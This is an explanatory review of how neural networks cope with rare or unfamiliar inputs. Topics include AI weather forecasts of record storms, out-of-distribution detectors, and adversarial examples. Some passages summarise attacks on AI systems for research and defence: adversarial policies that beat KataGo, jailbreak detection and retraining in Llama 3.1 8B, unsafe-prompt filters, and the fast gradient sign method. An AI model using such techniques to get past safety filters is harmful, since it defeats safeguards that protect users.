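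Each model forecast 20 Category 5 storms from 2018 to 2023, all with pressures below 970 hectopascals. The control did about as well as a model trained on all the data, although both made the storms somewhat too weak. The model trained without strong storms predicted that the Category 5 storms would stop strengthening soon after reaching 988 hectopascals, the limit of its training data, and its typical forecasts barely went below 980. When a forecast began with a storm already past the limit, this model predicted that the storm would weaken.

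This failure was regular but dangerous, because the model predicted a moderate storm with no sign that anything was wrong. A few forecasts reached 970, but only because the calculation had become unstable and was about to break down.

All three versions were about equally accurate on global weather, weaker cyclones and the paths of strong ones, so the usual measures of quality did not reveal the problem.

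The failing model's training data still included many storms outside the tropics with pressures well below 988 hPa, but these did not help. Tropical cyclones get their energy from rising warm, moist air and have their strongest winds near the centre. Storms at higher latitudes get theirs from temperature differences between air masses, and their winds follow a different pattern. The model had therefore not been trained on pressures this low in combination with the winds of a strong tropical cyclone.

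Training on strong tropical cyclones from one ocean did help the model forecast them in another. The researchers trained one version without strong storms from the western Pacific and another without those from the North Atlantic. Each could forecast Category 5 storms in the ocean where its training data had no strong ones, often with pressures well below 970 hPa. The version without the Pacific storms matched the fully trained model on 3 of the 13 Pacific storms. It did worse on the others, possibly because about half of the strong-storm data came from that ocean.

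### Record rain in Dubai

In April 2024, the United Arab Emirates had its heaviest rain on record. Magnusson, Hewson and Chevallier, in *Unprecedented rainfall in the United Arab Emirates*, report 144 millimetres at Dubai airport, about as much as normally falls there in a year and a half.

Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Beyond Training Data via Extrapolation versus Translocation*, examined how two AI models had forecast heavy rainfall around Dubai. In the ERA5 dataset, average rainfall over a 100 by 100 kilometre square around the city peaked at 60 millimetres in 12 hours, while the highest value there in the training data was 33. Google DeepMind's GraphCast predicted 55 millimetres five days ahead and about 41 eight days ahead. FuXi, a Chinese model, got the timing and location right five days ahead but predicted less than 33 millimetres.

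GraphCast's successful forecast involved less extrapolation than it seems, because the rain was unprecedented only for Dubai. The training data contained many similar storms elsewhere in the Northern Hemisphere, some with heavier rain. The researchers call learning from such storms "translocation". Even around Dubai, the wind speed and humidity were each within the range of the training data, though near its limits. But their combination was new, and it carried an unusual amount of moisture northwards.

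The researchers also measured which parts of the input affected GraphCast's rainfall forecast for Dubai. Most of the influence was local, but some came from as far away as the eastern Atlantic and the eastern Pacific. This shows that the model can use distant information, but not which training storms it learned from. Testing that directly would require retraining GraphCast without the similar storms, as the team had done with FourCastNet, but this was too expensive.

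GraphCast did much worse on the heaviest rain in the Northern Hemisphere. It poorly forecast five storms similar to the Dubai one, each with more than 90 millimetres of rain in 12 hours. The training data included rain this heavy, but very little of it. The team attributes the errors partly to this rarity and partly to spectral bias, since intense rain is concentrated in small areas.

Translocation may also explain some other successes. *An update to ECMWF's machine-learned weather forecast model AIFS* (2025) reports that the European weather centre's AI model forecast a record snowstorm on the US Gulf Coast in January 2025 ten days ahead, earlier than the centre's physical model did. The paper describes the storm as having no clear parallel in the training data, but heavy snow is common elsewhere, so the model may have had enough examples of the processes involved. This is also a single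 case, chosen by the model's developers.

### Do AI models underestimate records?

*Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (Zhang, Fischer and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger test. It covers 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records from 2020 alone, with each point on a map grid counted separately. GraphCast, FuXi and Huawei's Pangu-Weather were mostly more accurate overall than the European centre's main physical forecast, but less accurate on the records. They predicted too few records and underestimated how extreme they were, and the errors grew with the margin by which a record was broken.

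Messori, Lau and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing Data-Driven and Numerical Weather Prediction Forecasts of Extreme Weather*, reviewed 73 studies and similarly found that AI models are competitive with physical models on extremes of a kind found in their training data, but that the limited evidence on record-breaking extremes favours physical models. In one example, a cold front over the US High Plains in December 2022 lowered the temperature by 13.8 °C in ten seconds. AI models predicted the front's timing and location better than operational physical models did, but smoothed out the sudden drop.

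However, the review included only peer-reviewed papers, and almost all of its evidence on record-breaking events came from models that give a single forecast. Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026) argue in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat* that it is unfair to compare such models with physical ones. A model trained to minimize squared error predicts the average of the possible outcomes, while a physical model calculates one possible outcome in full.

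Suppose tomorrow's temperature has a 20% chance of reaching 40 °C, which would be a record, and an 80% chance of reaching 34 °C. A perfect model of the first kind predicts the average, 35.2 °C, so it never predicts the record. A physical model that picks between the two outcomes with the right probabilities predicts the record 20% of the time.

This explains why such AI models predict too few records, but it doesn't fully explain their larger errors. When the temperature does reach 40 °C, the average is wrong by 4.8 °C. The random physical forecast is exactly right a fifth of the time and wrong by 6 °C otherwise, so its typical error (the root mean square) is larger, at about 5.4 °C. The European centre's main forecast must therefore have had some other advantage on the records. Wessel and colleagues found that it was above the average of the centre's other physical forecasts in more than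 80% of heat records, whereas a random pick would be above it only about half the time.

Their stronger evidence comes from newer AI models that produce many possible forecasts. They compared two from Google DeepMind, GenCast and FGN (also called WeatherNext 2), with the European centre's set of 50 forecasts from a physical model for 2022. They scored each forecast probability by its squared distance from the outcome, with lower scores being better, so a 30% forecast of a record that does occur scores 0.49. Three days ahead, FGN's score for heat records was 24% better than the physical model's, and GenCast's was 21% better. Between 39% and 45% of the records were hotter than all 50 of the physical model's forecasts, while 9% to 17% were hotter than all of FGN's.

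These results depend partly on which data are treated as the truth. The main comparison used the starting conditions of the European centre's own forecasts, which contained 795,818 records. ERA5 contained 622,799, and only 317,268 appeared in both. The physical model scored better on records at some forecast times when the forecasts were compared with ERA5. The AI models again scored better against measurements from 5,778 weather stations, but their lead was smaller, at 7% to 10% for forecasts three days ahead.

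The study does not show that AI models can extrapolate, and Wessel and colleagues don't claim it does. They counted a temperature in 2022 as a record if it exceeded every value from 1979 to 2017 for the same place, month and hour. A record for London in July may be an ordinary temperature in Madrid, so a model could predict it through translocation, using what it learned from Madrid. The results cover only temperature in a single year. It is still unclear whether AI models can predict rain or cyclones more extreme than any in the historical record.

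### Better paths, weaker winds

In *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?*, Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026) tested the newer models on 178 tropical cyclones. They compared predicted paths by how much probability each set of forecasts gave to the area around the storm's actual position. They left out storms for which a model produced too few identifiable tracks.

| Model | Years | Storms compared | Share on which it beat the European physical model |
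|---|---|---|---|
| FourCastNet 3 | 2021–2023 | 106 | 58% |
| GenCast | 2021–2023 | 106 | 68% |
| GenCast, operational version | 2025 | 41 | 78% |
| FGN | 2025 | 41 | about 90% |

The operational GenCast and FGN also located the strongest winds more accurately. But they underestimated the speed of those winds, especially in the earlier part of the forecast, whereas the physical model's average error stayed below 10%.

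The difference is most likely because the winds that steer a cyclone are common, while the winds near its centre are not. However, *AI Models Still Lag Behind Traditional Numerical Models in Predicting Sudden-Turning Typhoons* (2025) reports that Pangu-Weather predicted cyclone paths better than physical models overall but did worse on rare sudden turns, such as those of Typhoon Khanun in 2023.

The weak winds may also come from the training data, because ERA5 underestimates the peak winds of cyclones. Developers had further trained both operational models on the European centre's more detailed data, yet the models' storms remained closer in strength to those in ERA5. Chalumeau and colleagues suggest that the earlier training on ERA5 still had an influence, but they could not establish this with their experiment.

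Even so, the errors were orderly. The models' storms were too weak but had a realistic relationship between wind and pressure. In real cyclones, stronger winds go with lower pressure. The correlation between the two was −0.83 in FGN's forecasts and −0.84 in GenCast's, compared with −0.88 in the European centre's data.

### Go programs that lose to weak play

An opponent in a game can search for a model's weaknesses. KataGo, a program that plays the board game Go far better than any human, learned mainly by playing against itself. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained another program solely to beat it. The attacker won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings, although human amateurs could easily beat the attacker.

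In Go, a player captures a group of stones by occupying every empty point next to it. The attacker's best strategy was to let KataGo surround a small group with a large ring of stones, then gradually surround the ring. KataGo didn't defend the ring until it was too late. Other superhuman Go programs had the same weakness. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur player who worked on the research, learned the strategy and won 14 of 15 games against a program based on KataGo, without computer help during play.

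Strong players rarely let such rings form, so KataGo had hardly any examples of them from its games against itself. The board is the usual size and every small part of it looks ordinary, but the overall arrangement is unfamiliar. This is a gap in the data, like the missing combination of wind and humidity over Dubai, rather than a simple case of going outside the range of the game.

KataGo's developers added ring positions to its training, which made the original attack much less effective. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested this defence and two others by training a new attacker against each:

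| Defence | New attacker's win rate |
|---|---|
| Training on hand-made ring positions | 91% |
| Repeated rounds of attack and retraining | 81% |
| A new network design, the vision transformer | 78% |

The defences worked against some of the old attacks, but none withstood the new ones. Most of the reliable new attacks were variations on the ring strategy, so the added examples had taught KataGo to handle particular kinds of ring but not rings in general.

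One conjecture is that the network estimates a group's safety by passing information from stone to stone. In a ring, the information can travel all the way round, so the network may count the same empty points more than once. If so, more examples will help only if training on them produces a different calculation. Otherwise, each new batch covers only some arrangements of stones, and an attacker can search the enormous number that remain.

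### Filling a gap or extending a range

More data can help by filling a gap between familiar cases or by extending the range they cover. The FourCastNet experiment shows the difference. Removing a random quarter of the training data made no clear difference, but removing the strongest storms made Category 5 forecasts fail. The model could partly compensate for strong storms missing from one ocean by learning from those in another, but it had no comparable examples when they were missing everywhere.

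A network cannot fill every gap in this way. Messori and colleagues describe an experiment with the Lorenz system, three equations that produce a simple form of chaotic motion. A network trained on the whole pattern reproduced it almost perfectly. When the researchers removed part of the pattern from the training data, the network did very badly on that part. The remaining data surrounded the gap but apparently contained nothing similar enough to the missing part.

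It is also hard to tell whether a network has extended its range or filled a gap. Tsao, Chaney and colleagues (2026), in *Generated storm lifecycles fill the rare-event tail of short rainfall records*, built StormGen, a model that takes the first hours of rain over southeast Texas and generates possible continuations. They removed 96 of the most extreme stretches of rain from its training data, including Hurricane Harvey, then had it generate 32 continuations from the start of each one. For a typical storm, about a third of the continuations came within a factor of 1.25 of both its duration and its peak intensity. This share did not fall steadily as the storms became more extreme.

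This seems to conflict with the FourCastNet result, but the two tests differ. FourCastNet had to predict what a storm would do, while StormGen had to produce a range of possibilities that included something similar. Tsao and colleagues also told StormGen to generate an extreme storm, without giving it the real storm's duration or intensity. They had removed storms with extreme combinations of duration and intensity from the training data, but long storms and intense storms may each have remained. If so, StormGen could have succeeded by combining them.

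If no examples of an extreme event exist, a physical model can sometimes supply them. Lancelin, Wikner and colleagues (2025), in *AI-Boosted Rare Event Sampling to Characterize Extreme Weather*, trained an AI model on 100 years of weather simulated by a simple physical climate model. When the AI model generated heatwaves by itself, it got their frequency wrong, even for heatwaves that occur about once a decade.

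They then combined the two models by starting 400 simulations with the physical model and regularly using the AI model to forecast which ones were heading towards a heatwave. They copied those simulations, stopped some of the others and corrected the final probabilities for this selection. This gave accurate frequencies for heatwaves that occur once in tens of thousands of years, with roughly a hundredth of the usual computation for the rarest events.

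The AI model only ranked the simulations, while the physical model produced the extreme weather. Lancelin and colleagues suggest using the simulated heatwaves to train better AI models, but they have not tested this. An AI model trained on them would also inherit any errors in the physical model's extremes, and the study did not check those extremes against the real climate.

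## Can a network recognise an unfamiliar input and respond cautiously?

No training set contains every rare event, so a network will sometimes receive inputs unlike anything it was trained on. A system that recognised such inputs could decline to answer or pass them to a person. A detector scores each input and flags it if the score crosses a threshold.

Researchers usually grade detectors by AUROC, the probability that a detector rates a random unfamiliar input as more unfamiliar than a random familiar one. A perfect detector has an AUROC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5. Researchers also set the threshold so that the detector accepts 95% of familiar inputs, then measure what fraction of unfamiliar ones it accepts.

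### The highest class probability

The simplest score is the probability that a classifier assigns to its top class. If a picture gets 55% for "cat" and 45% for "dog", the score is 0.55. This works to the extent that unfamiliar inputs push a network towards the same cautious prediction, as they often do.

A low probability can also mean that a familiar picture is ambiguous. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) tested networks on ImageNet pictures that fit several labels. These pictures come from the training distribution, but the AUROC for distinguishing them from pictures of unseen classes was only about 0.6.

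A network can also make the opposite error and be confident about something new. A network trained to separate cars from trucks learns only the features that differ between them, so it may confidently label a dog a truck if the dog happens to share some of the truck's features. In the same study, ImageNet classifiers were as confident about photographs of striped textures as about familiar pictures. Across 14 networks, detectors based on class scores accepted more than 60% of unfamiliar pictures on average when set to accept 95% of familiar ones.

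### Disagreement among separately trained networks

An ensemble is a group of networks trained separately, usually from different random starts. If one network gives "cat" 100% and another gives "dog" 100%, their average prediction is 50% for each, the same as if both were undecided. To distinguish these cases, researchers measure uncertainty as entropy, which for two classes is 1 bit at 50–50 and 0 at certainty. They subtract the average entropy of the individual predictions from the entropy of the average prediction. The difference is 1 bit when the two networks disagree and 0 when both are undecided, so it measures disagreement rather than ambiguity.

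Disagreement between networks does not reveal a mistake that they all make. Rocha and colleagues trained an ensemble of ReLU networks on 1/r², where r is the distance from the origin, and tested it at unseen distances. The ensemble's disagreement was only 9% of its error, because every network continued in a straight line in much the same direction. Another ensemble had the calculation of r built in. At unseen angles it remained accurate and its disagreement was a fair guide to its error, but at unseen distances it did even worse than the first.

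### Distance in the network's internal space

A third method compares an input's features, the numbers in the last hidden layer, with those of the training examples. The usual measure is the Mahalanobis distance, which divides each difference by how much that feature normally varies. For independent features, the squared distance from a class is the sum of

((feature − class average) / standard deviation)²

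A difference of 5 adds 0.25 to the sum if the standard deviation is 10, but 25 if it is 1. The full version also accounts for correlations between features. The detector uses the distance to the nearest class.

Detecting unfamiliar inputs by their distance from the training data in feature space fails if the network never learned the features that would distinguish them. Li and colleagues trained a network on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then tried to use this distance to detect dogs. The AUROC was 0.537, barely better than guessing, because the features of dogs and cats overlapped.

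Even when a network has features that could help it detect unfamiliar inputs, irrelevant features can obscure them. When the researchers used the unfamiliar pictures themselves to choose the most useful directions in the feature space, AUROC rose by more than 10 percentage points on average. But the best directions for detecting one kind of unfamiliar picture made other kinds harder to detect, so a developer cannot choose them in advance without knowing which kind to expect.

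Larger networks have features that better separate familiar from unfamiliar inputs, but the separation is still imperfect. The team trained a linear classifier on examples of both, an advantage that no real detector has. Even with features from DINOv2, a very large vision model, the classifier scored more than 5 percentage points below perfect. The team calls this remaining error irreducible, although a nonlinear classifier might lower it.

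### A Bayesian last layer

A Bayesian last layer replaces the layer's single set of weights with a bell-shaped distribution of possible weights, while the earlier layers stay fixed. In the common Laplace approximation, this distribution is centred on the trained weights and is wide in directions where changing them barely affects the training loss. The network averages its predictions over the distribution.

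Averaging predictions over the possible weights can keep a ReLU classifier from becoming nearly certain far from its training data. Far out in a given direction, the leading class's advantage in score grows in proportion to distance, but so does its spread across the possible weights. With two classes, if the average advantage is twice its standard deviation, 97.7% of the possible weights give that class the higher score, so confidence levels off at 97.7%.

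More training data makes the distribution narrower, which weakens the protection. Four times as much data typically halves the standard deviation, which raises the limit in this example to 99.997%. Li and colleagues saw a similar effect in a three-class experiment, where adding familiar examples made the Bayesian layer worse at detection and closer to an ordinary network. They argue that this kind of uncertainty cannot be the right signal, because it disappears with unlimited data while unfamiliar inputs still exist. However, more data does not narrow the distribution in directions where the training features never vary, so some of the protection can remain.

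### How good are current detectors?

Recent methods improve slightly on these signals. *MahaVar* (2026) adds a measure of how much an input's distances to the classes vary. With ImageNet as the familiar data, it did best on both collections of similar but unseen objects and on two of three collections of very different pictures.

Another signal is curvature, or how sharply the loss bends as the network's parameters change. Park, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Exploiting Local Flatness for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection*, measured the largest curvature for a network trained on small photographs of ten kinds of object. It was about 203 on familiar pictures, 1,228 on similar but unseen kinds, and 3,417 on very different pictures. For an ImageNet network, the values were closer together: 702, 1,171 and 1,972. Calculating curvature over all the parameters is slow, so their detector estimates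 it from the last layer's features, which takes about as much computation as an ordinary prediction. The detector improved average AUROC by 1.63% over earlier methods.

These averages hide cases where detectors do worse. *Feature Bank Enhancement for Distance-based Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) reports that distance methods easily detect inputs very different from the training data but do worse on similar ones. According to *Beyond the Class Subspace* (2026), standard detectors also do worse when all the training data come from one narrow field, such as medical imaging. The usual benchmarks miss this because their training images are so varied.

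A more direct approach might be to model how probable each input is under the training distribution and flag the improbable ones. But a more accurate model of the familiar data can be worse at detecting unfamiliar inputs. In an example from Li and colleagues, familiar numbers follow a standard bell curve centred on 0, and unfamiliar ones follow the same curve centred on 2. The exact model of the familiar numbers gives an AUROC of about 0.86. A wrong model, centred far to the left, gives 0.92 because it assigns lower probabilities to larger numbers. If the unfamiliar numbers were centred on −2 instead, the wrong model would score only 0.08. The best detector therefore depends on what the unfamiliar inputs are like, which can't be learned from the familiar data.

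### Far from the data but answerable

Even a perfect measure of an input's distance from the training data would not show whether those data determine the answer. Rocha and colleagues demonstrate this with a radial chirp, a wave whose ripples get closer together farther from the centre. Its height at distance r from the centre is sin(r²). They trained on 1,200 points with r between 1 and 2.2, then tested on points with r between 2.2 and 4.

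The training data cover values of r² from 1 to 4.84, and the sine repeats every 2π, or about 6.28. The distant questions cover r² from 4.84 to 16. Within that range, the wave repeats the part covered by the training data from 7.28 to 11.12 and again from 13.57 to 16. These two bands make up 6.27 of the range's 11.16, so 56.2% of the questions should be answerable from the training data and the rule. In the researchers' sample, the share was 56.3%.

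A program that searched through combinations of mathematical operations found the exact rule, and its error was about 10⁻¹⁶ on the questions that the training data was enough to answer. An ensemble of six networks had an error of 4.43 on the same questions, although the true answer is always between −1 and 1. The disagreement among the six networks was only about a quarter of the ensemble's error. The ensemble's error was about the same, at 4.21, on the questions that the training data was not enough to answer.

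The usual warning signals, distance from the training data and disagreement, were higher for the answerable questions than for the unanswerable ones (distance averaged 1.16 against 0.82). A system that used either signal to pick out the unanswerable questions would have done worse than chance, with AUROCs of about 0.31 for distance and 0.33 for disagreement.

The ranking is backward partly because the outermost band of questions happened to be answerable. If the questions had ended at r = 3.68, just before that band, the average distances would have been nearly equal, and distance would have been almost useless rather than misleading. In either case, the rule determines where the answerable bands lie, and distance contains no information about the rule.

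The researchers had also helped the program by including sine among its operations. When they removed it, the program returned a wrong formula, and the best formula's squared error on the training data rose from about 10⁻³² to 0.022. An error that large was suspicious because the data had no noise. With noisy measurements, it would be harder to notice. "Answerable" here also assumes that the rule continues to hold, which the training data cannot guarantee.

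An input close to the training data may still be unanswerable if the correct output jumps nearby. When the correct output changes gradually, distance from the data can help a network judge when to be cautious, but it measures how unfamiliar an input is rather than whether the data determine the answer.

### Counting features inside a language model

For language models, Suresh and colleagues measure unfamiliarity with a sparse autoencoder. This is a small network that learns to rebuild a model's internal activity from a long list of features, using only a few at a time. They expect an unfamiliar text to need more features, to leave a larger error in the rebuilt activity, or both. Their score is

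(rebuilding error / typical error) + the sum over features of strength × ln((1 − p) / p)

where p is how often a feature is active on the training data. A feature that is active 1% of the time has a weight of 4.6, one that is active half the time has a weight of 0, and more common features have negative weights. Rare features therefore raise the score most.

They tested the idea on the letter-by-letter model they had trained on simple stories without typos. As they misspelled more words, the number of active features grew almost steadily, and with a typo in every word it was nearly 30% higher than with none. The typos didn't change the length of the text, so longer inputs cannot explain the increase.

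The average score rose from 527.9 for clean text to 568.7 when half the words had typos. When 20% of the words had typos, many texts still scored within the normal range, so the score would not flag them. The score was almost uncorrelated with entropy and Mahalanobis distance, which suggests that the three detect different things. It was also better than either at selecting texts for further training. A model retrained on high-scoring texts ended with a loss more than 3% lower than one retrained on low-scoring texts.

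The researchers then applied the method to jailbreaks, prompts designed to make a model answer requests it should refuse. In Llama 3.1 8B, successful jailbreaks activated more features than unsuccessful ones. They retrained the model so that its features on successful jailbreaks resembled those on unsuccessful ones. This cut the jailbreak success rate on new prompts from 46% to 7%. The model's general knowledge barely declined, and it did not refuse harmless requests more often.

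It is less clear that the retraining works by correcting unfamiliarity. When the team used the same method on questions about badly transcribed speech, accuracy rose from 49.5% to 58.3%. It also rose from 60.0% to 67.9% on the clean versions, so most of the gain may have come from practice at the task.

### Treating unsafe prompts as untypical

Most safety filters learn from examples of harmful text and can miss new kinds of attack. Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues (2026), in *Trust the Typical*, propose learning only what safe prompts look like and flagging everything else. They collected about 40,000 safe prompts and used three existing models to turn each one into a vector. They then drew a ball around each safe prompt, just large enough to contain its nearest safe neighbours. Two of their four measures are whether a new prompt falls inside any of these balls and how many contain it. The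 other two use balls around the new prompts, so a prompt's score depends partly on which other prompts the system tests with it.

They set each filter to catch 95% of harmful texts. On one collection of offensive posts, their filter then wrongly flagged 2.0% of the safe texts, while the best alternative, the commercial filter Perspective, wrongly flagged 51.7%.

That comparison probably makes the method look better than it is. The safe texts were instructions for chatbots, whereas the offensive ones came from social media, so a filter could do well by recognising the style of a social media post. When safe and harmful responses came from the same dataset and differed only slightly, every method did about as well as guessing. The researchers blame the dataset, whose "safe" responses included a lot of profanity.

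Other tests gave mixed results. The filter did well on harmful requests disguised as study questions, with an AUROC of 0.98. On a benchmark of harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, one version wrongly flagged 22%, compared with 15% for Llama Guard 3, a conventional filter. On several collections of subtler attacks, it flagged more than half of the safe prompts. Unfamiliarity is at best a partial sign of danger, because harmful requests can be worded typically and harmless ones can be strange.

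### Learning to detect what one has never seen

Detection also has mathematical limits when all the training examples are familiar. *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2024) proves that no method can succeed in general if familiar and unfamiliar inputs may overlap. Even without overlap, detectors built from ordinary fully connected networks can learn the task in general only if the number of possible inputs is finite. The paper concludes that no single detector will work everywhere.

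*A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) extends the second result to any kind of detector. A finite set of examples is compatible with infinitely many ways of dividing inputs into familiar and unfamiliar. A detector designed to handle all of them must reject almost every input outside that set, including new inputs of a familiar kind. If a fraction *a* of inputs is unfamiliar, no method can guarantee an expected error rate below *a*(1 − *a*). When 10% of inputs are unfamiliar, this limit is 9%, only slightly better than the 10% error rate from accepting every input.

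Extra assumptions can make the problem solvable:

| Assumption, in addition to no overlap | Can a detector learn? | Can one say in advance how many examples are enough? |
|---|---|---|
| None | No | No |
| A known minimum distance separates the two kinds | Yes | Only if the familiar inputs fit in a region of known size |
| The density of either kind changes gradually, within a known limit | Yes | Only if the familiar inputs fit in a region of known size |
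| The familiar inputs fill a convex region | Not with two or more dimensions | Not with two or more dimensions |
| As above, and their probability is spread out as a density | Yes | Not with two or more dimensions |

If the minimum distance between familiar and unfamiliar inputs is known, the detector can accept any input within that distance of a training example. It never accepts an unfamiliar input, and it rejects fewer familiar ones as training examples are added. But it may need an enormous number of examples. If the familiar region is ten times as wide as the minimum distance in each of ten dimensions, covering it takes very roughly ten billion examples.

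A detector that accepts only points inside the convex hull of a sample can fail even when the familiar region is convex, because most of the probability may lie on the region's boundary. Suppose almost all familiar points lie on the edge of a disc. The convex hull of any finite sample is a polygon that touches the edge only at its corners, so the detector rejects nearly every new familiar point.

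Real detectors often do better than the general theorems suggest, probably because real data satisfy some of these assumptions. Someone still has to decide which assumptions hold, because there is no way to confirm from the familiar examples alone that unfamiliar inputs will be far from them.

### Choosing when to abstain

When unfamiliar inputs are rare, most of a detector's alarms may be false. Suppose that 1% of 10,000 inputs are unfamiliar, and that a detector catches 40% of them while wrongly flagging 5% of the familiar ones. It raises 535 alarms, of which 40 are correct, and misses 60 unfamiliar inputs. The right threshold therefore depends on how common unfamiliar inputs are and on how much harm a wrong answer or an unnecessary refusal would do.

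Avoiding mistakes is also a different goal from detecting unfamiliar inputs. Declining to label an ambiguous but familiar picture counts as an error for a detector, yet it may be the right decision. A medical classifier should ideally work on unfamiliar scans from a new hospital instead of rejecting them. To avoid mistakes, a class probability that reliably matches the chance of being right may be more useful than a perfect test of familiarity.

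Training a network to be cautious can sacrifice such useful answers. Li and colleagues used a method called outlier exposure, which trains a network to be uncertain on a collection of unrelated pictures. The network got better at detecting most kinds of unseen object, but its accuracy on altered versions of familiar objects fell by more than 10%. They also added an "unfamiliar" class to a network that distinguished keyboards from porcupines, using cups and skyscrapers as examples of unfamiliar objects. The new class worked for bottles and cans, which resemble cups, but not for hamsters and mice.

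A network that recognises a problem with its input may still respond poorly. When Suresh and colleagues put typos in 5% of the words in exam questions, the accuracy of GPT-5-thinking-nano, a small OpenAI reasoning model, fell from 91.3% to 86.5%, even though most of its written reasoning suggested that it had noticed the typos.

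## Is near-linear behaviour the cause of fragility or its cure?

A developer can try to limit how strongly a network responds to a strange input instead of trying to detect it. The hardest test of such a limit is an adversarial example, an input that someone has slightly altered to make a model get it wrong. In the early 2010s, researchers found that changes too small for people to see could make a good image classifier mislabel a picture. Some blamed the extreme nonlinearity of deep networks. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) argued instead that networks are fragile because they are too linear. Yet some later defences try to make networks more linear.

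### How small changes add up

Suppose a model takes a colour picture of 32 by 32 pixels, which has 3,072 pixel values, and outputs a weighted sum of those values. The weights have an average absolute value of 0.1. An attacker changes every pixel value by 0.03, on a scale from 0 to 1, raising it where the weight is positive and lowering it where the weight is negative. All the changes push the output in the same direction, so it moves by 3,072 × 0.1 × 0.03, or about 9.

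Random changes of the same size would mostly cancel out and typically move the output by only about 0.17. With ten pixel values instead of 3,072, even the coordinated change would move the output by only 0.03. The attack therefore requires many inputs and a coordinated direction, but no nonlinearity.

Goodfellow and colleagues suggested that deep networks fail in the same way, because their designers choose units such as ReLUs that behave almost linearly and are easy to train. They tested this with an attack, the fast gradient sign method. It calculates how the loss would change with each pixel value, then moves every value by the same amount in the direction that raises the loss. For a linear classifier with two classes, this is the worst possible change of that size.

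A linear classifier that told handwritten 3s from 7s with 1.6% error got 99% of the altered digits wrong. A deep network misclassified 89.4% of altered digits, with an average confidence of 97.6% in its mistakes. The changes were a quarter of the brightness range, which people can see but easily read through. As the changes grew, the network's scores for the ten digits moved along nearly straight lines.

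The linear explanation also accounts for the puzzling fact that pictures altered to fool one network often fool others. When the deep network and a linear classifier both got an altered digit wrong, they chose the same wrong label 84.6% of the time. Averaging the predictions of twelve networks hardly helped, since the group still got 91.1% of the digits wrong when the attack targeted all twelve.

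*Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested the explanation more directly. If it were exactly true, a picture and its altered copy would lie in the same linear region. They lay in different regions, and the attack crossed more region boundaries than a change in a random direction did. This rules out the exact version of the explanation, but neighbouring regions often have nearly the same formula, so the output could still change almost linearly between the two pictures.

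### Hidden patterns and misplaced boundaries

Another explanation is that networks rely on patterns that predict the label but that people cannot see. The main evidence comes from an experiment by Andrew Ilyas and colleagues, which Davis (2024) describes in the LessWrong post *Ironing Out the Squiggles*. In a simplified version, researchers alter photographs of birds until a network classifies them as bicycles, then label them "bicycle". They do the reverse with photographs of bicycles. To a person, every label now looks wrong. Yet a new network trained only on these pictures does well on ordinary photographs with the correct labels.

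The new network must have learned something from the alterations, because the visible shapes consistently pointed to the wrong answer. Different networks can learn the same hidden patterns, which helps explain why attacks transfer between them.

Later work disputes how much this explains. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) argues that if the hidden patterns were as useful as ordinary image features, a network should be able to learn good general representations from them alone. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) separates attacks that use such patterns from "adversarial bugs", which exploit weaknesses specific to one set of weights. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) points instead to superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has dimensions, so the features interfere with one another.

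A third explanation is that training can leave a boundary badly misplaced without causing errors in ordinary tests. Justin Gilmer and colleagues trained a network to distinguish points on two spheres with the same centre and radii of 1 and 1.3. The network's boundary was an ellipsoid, a stretched sphere, which should have lain between the two. After training on a million examples, the network made no errors on 10 million new points, yet most of the ellipsoid's axes were too short or too long.

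For example, suppose the network squares a point's 500 coordinates, multiplies half of the squares by 0.5 and the other half by 1.1, and adds them up. It assigns the point to the inner sphere if the total is below 1. A random point's length is spread over many coordinates, so the total is close to 0.8 on the inner sphere and 1.35 on the outer one. Both are more than ten standard deviations from the threshold, so random tests would practically never find an error.

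But a point on the inner sphere with all its length in a coordinate of the second kind gets a total of 1.1 and is misclassified. For a typical inner point, the nearest misclassified point on the same sphere is about 0.36 away, while a random inner point is about 1.4 away. An attacker who searches for mistakes will therefore find them close to correctly classified points.

These explanations are compatible. Near-linearity explains how small changes add up, hidden patterns explain why a network is sensitive to particular combinations of these changes, and the spheres explain why high test accuracy doesn't rule out nearby errors. Researchers still don't agree on how much each contributes in large modern networks.

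### Training against the worst change

The most common defence is adversarial training. For each training picture, it searches for the change within a size limit that raises the loss most, then trains the network to label the altered picture correctly. Goodfellow and colleagues used this to cut the error on attacked digits from 89.4% to 17.9%. Training with random noise of the same size left the error between 86% and 90%. The adversarially trained network's average confidence in its remaining mistakes was still 81.4%.

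Their search took one step. Aleksander Madry and colleagues later used many small steps, bringing the change back within the permitted size after each one. Even this search can miss the worst change, so adversarial training does not guarantee that a network will withstand every change within the permitted size. In *Lipschitz Thinking*, Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) describe a recurring pattern in which a defence works against known attacks, then fails against a stronger or better-tuned attack.

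Researchers now measure this kind of robustness with a standard set of attacks. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, used the results to calculate how much ordinary accuracy 186 defended models had given up. For three of the four tests, the averages were:

| Pictures | Largest change to each pixel value | Accuracy without attack | Accuracy under attack | Accuracy lost, compared with a similar undefended network |
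|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs, 10 classes) | 8/255 | 87.5% | 53.4% | 7.6 points |
| CIFAR-100 (small photographs, 100 classes) | 8/255 | 66.6% | 32.1% | 17.5 points |
| ImageNet | 4/255 | 73.1% | 46.7% | 8.5 points |

About half of the comparisons used a related network design because no figure existed for the exact one. With exact matches only, the loss in accuracy on CIFAR-100 was 14 points. The most robust CIFAR-10 model reached 93.6% accuracy without attack and 75.28% under attack, while the best undefended model reached 99.5% without attack.

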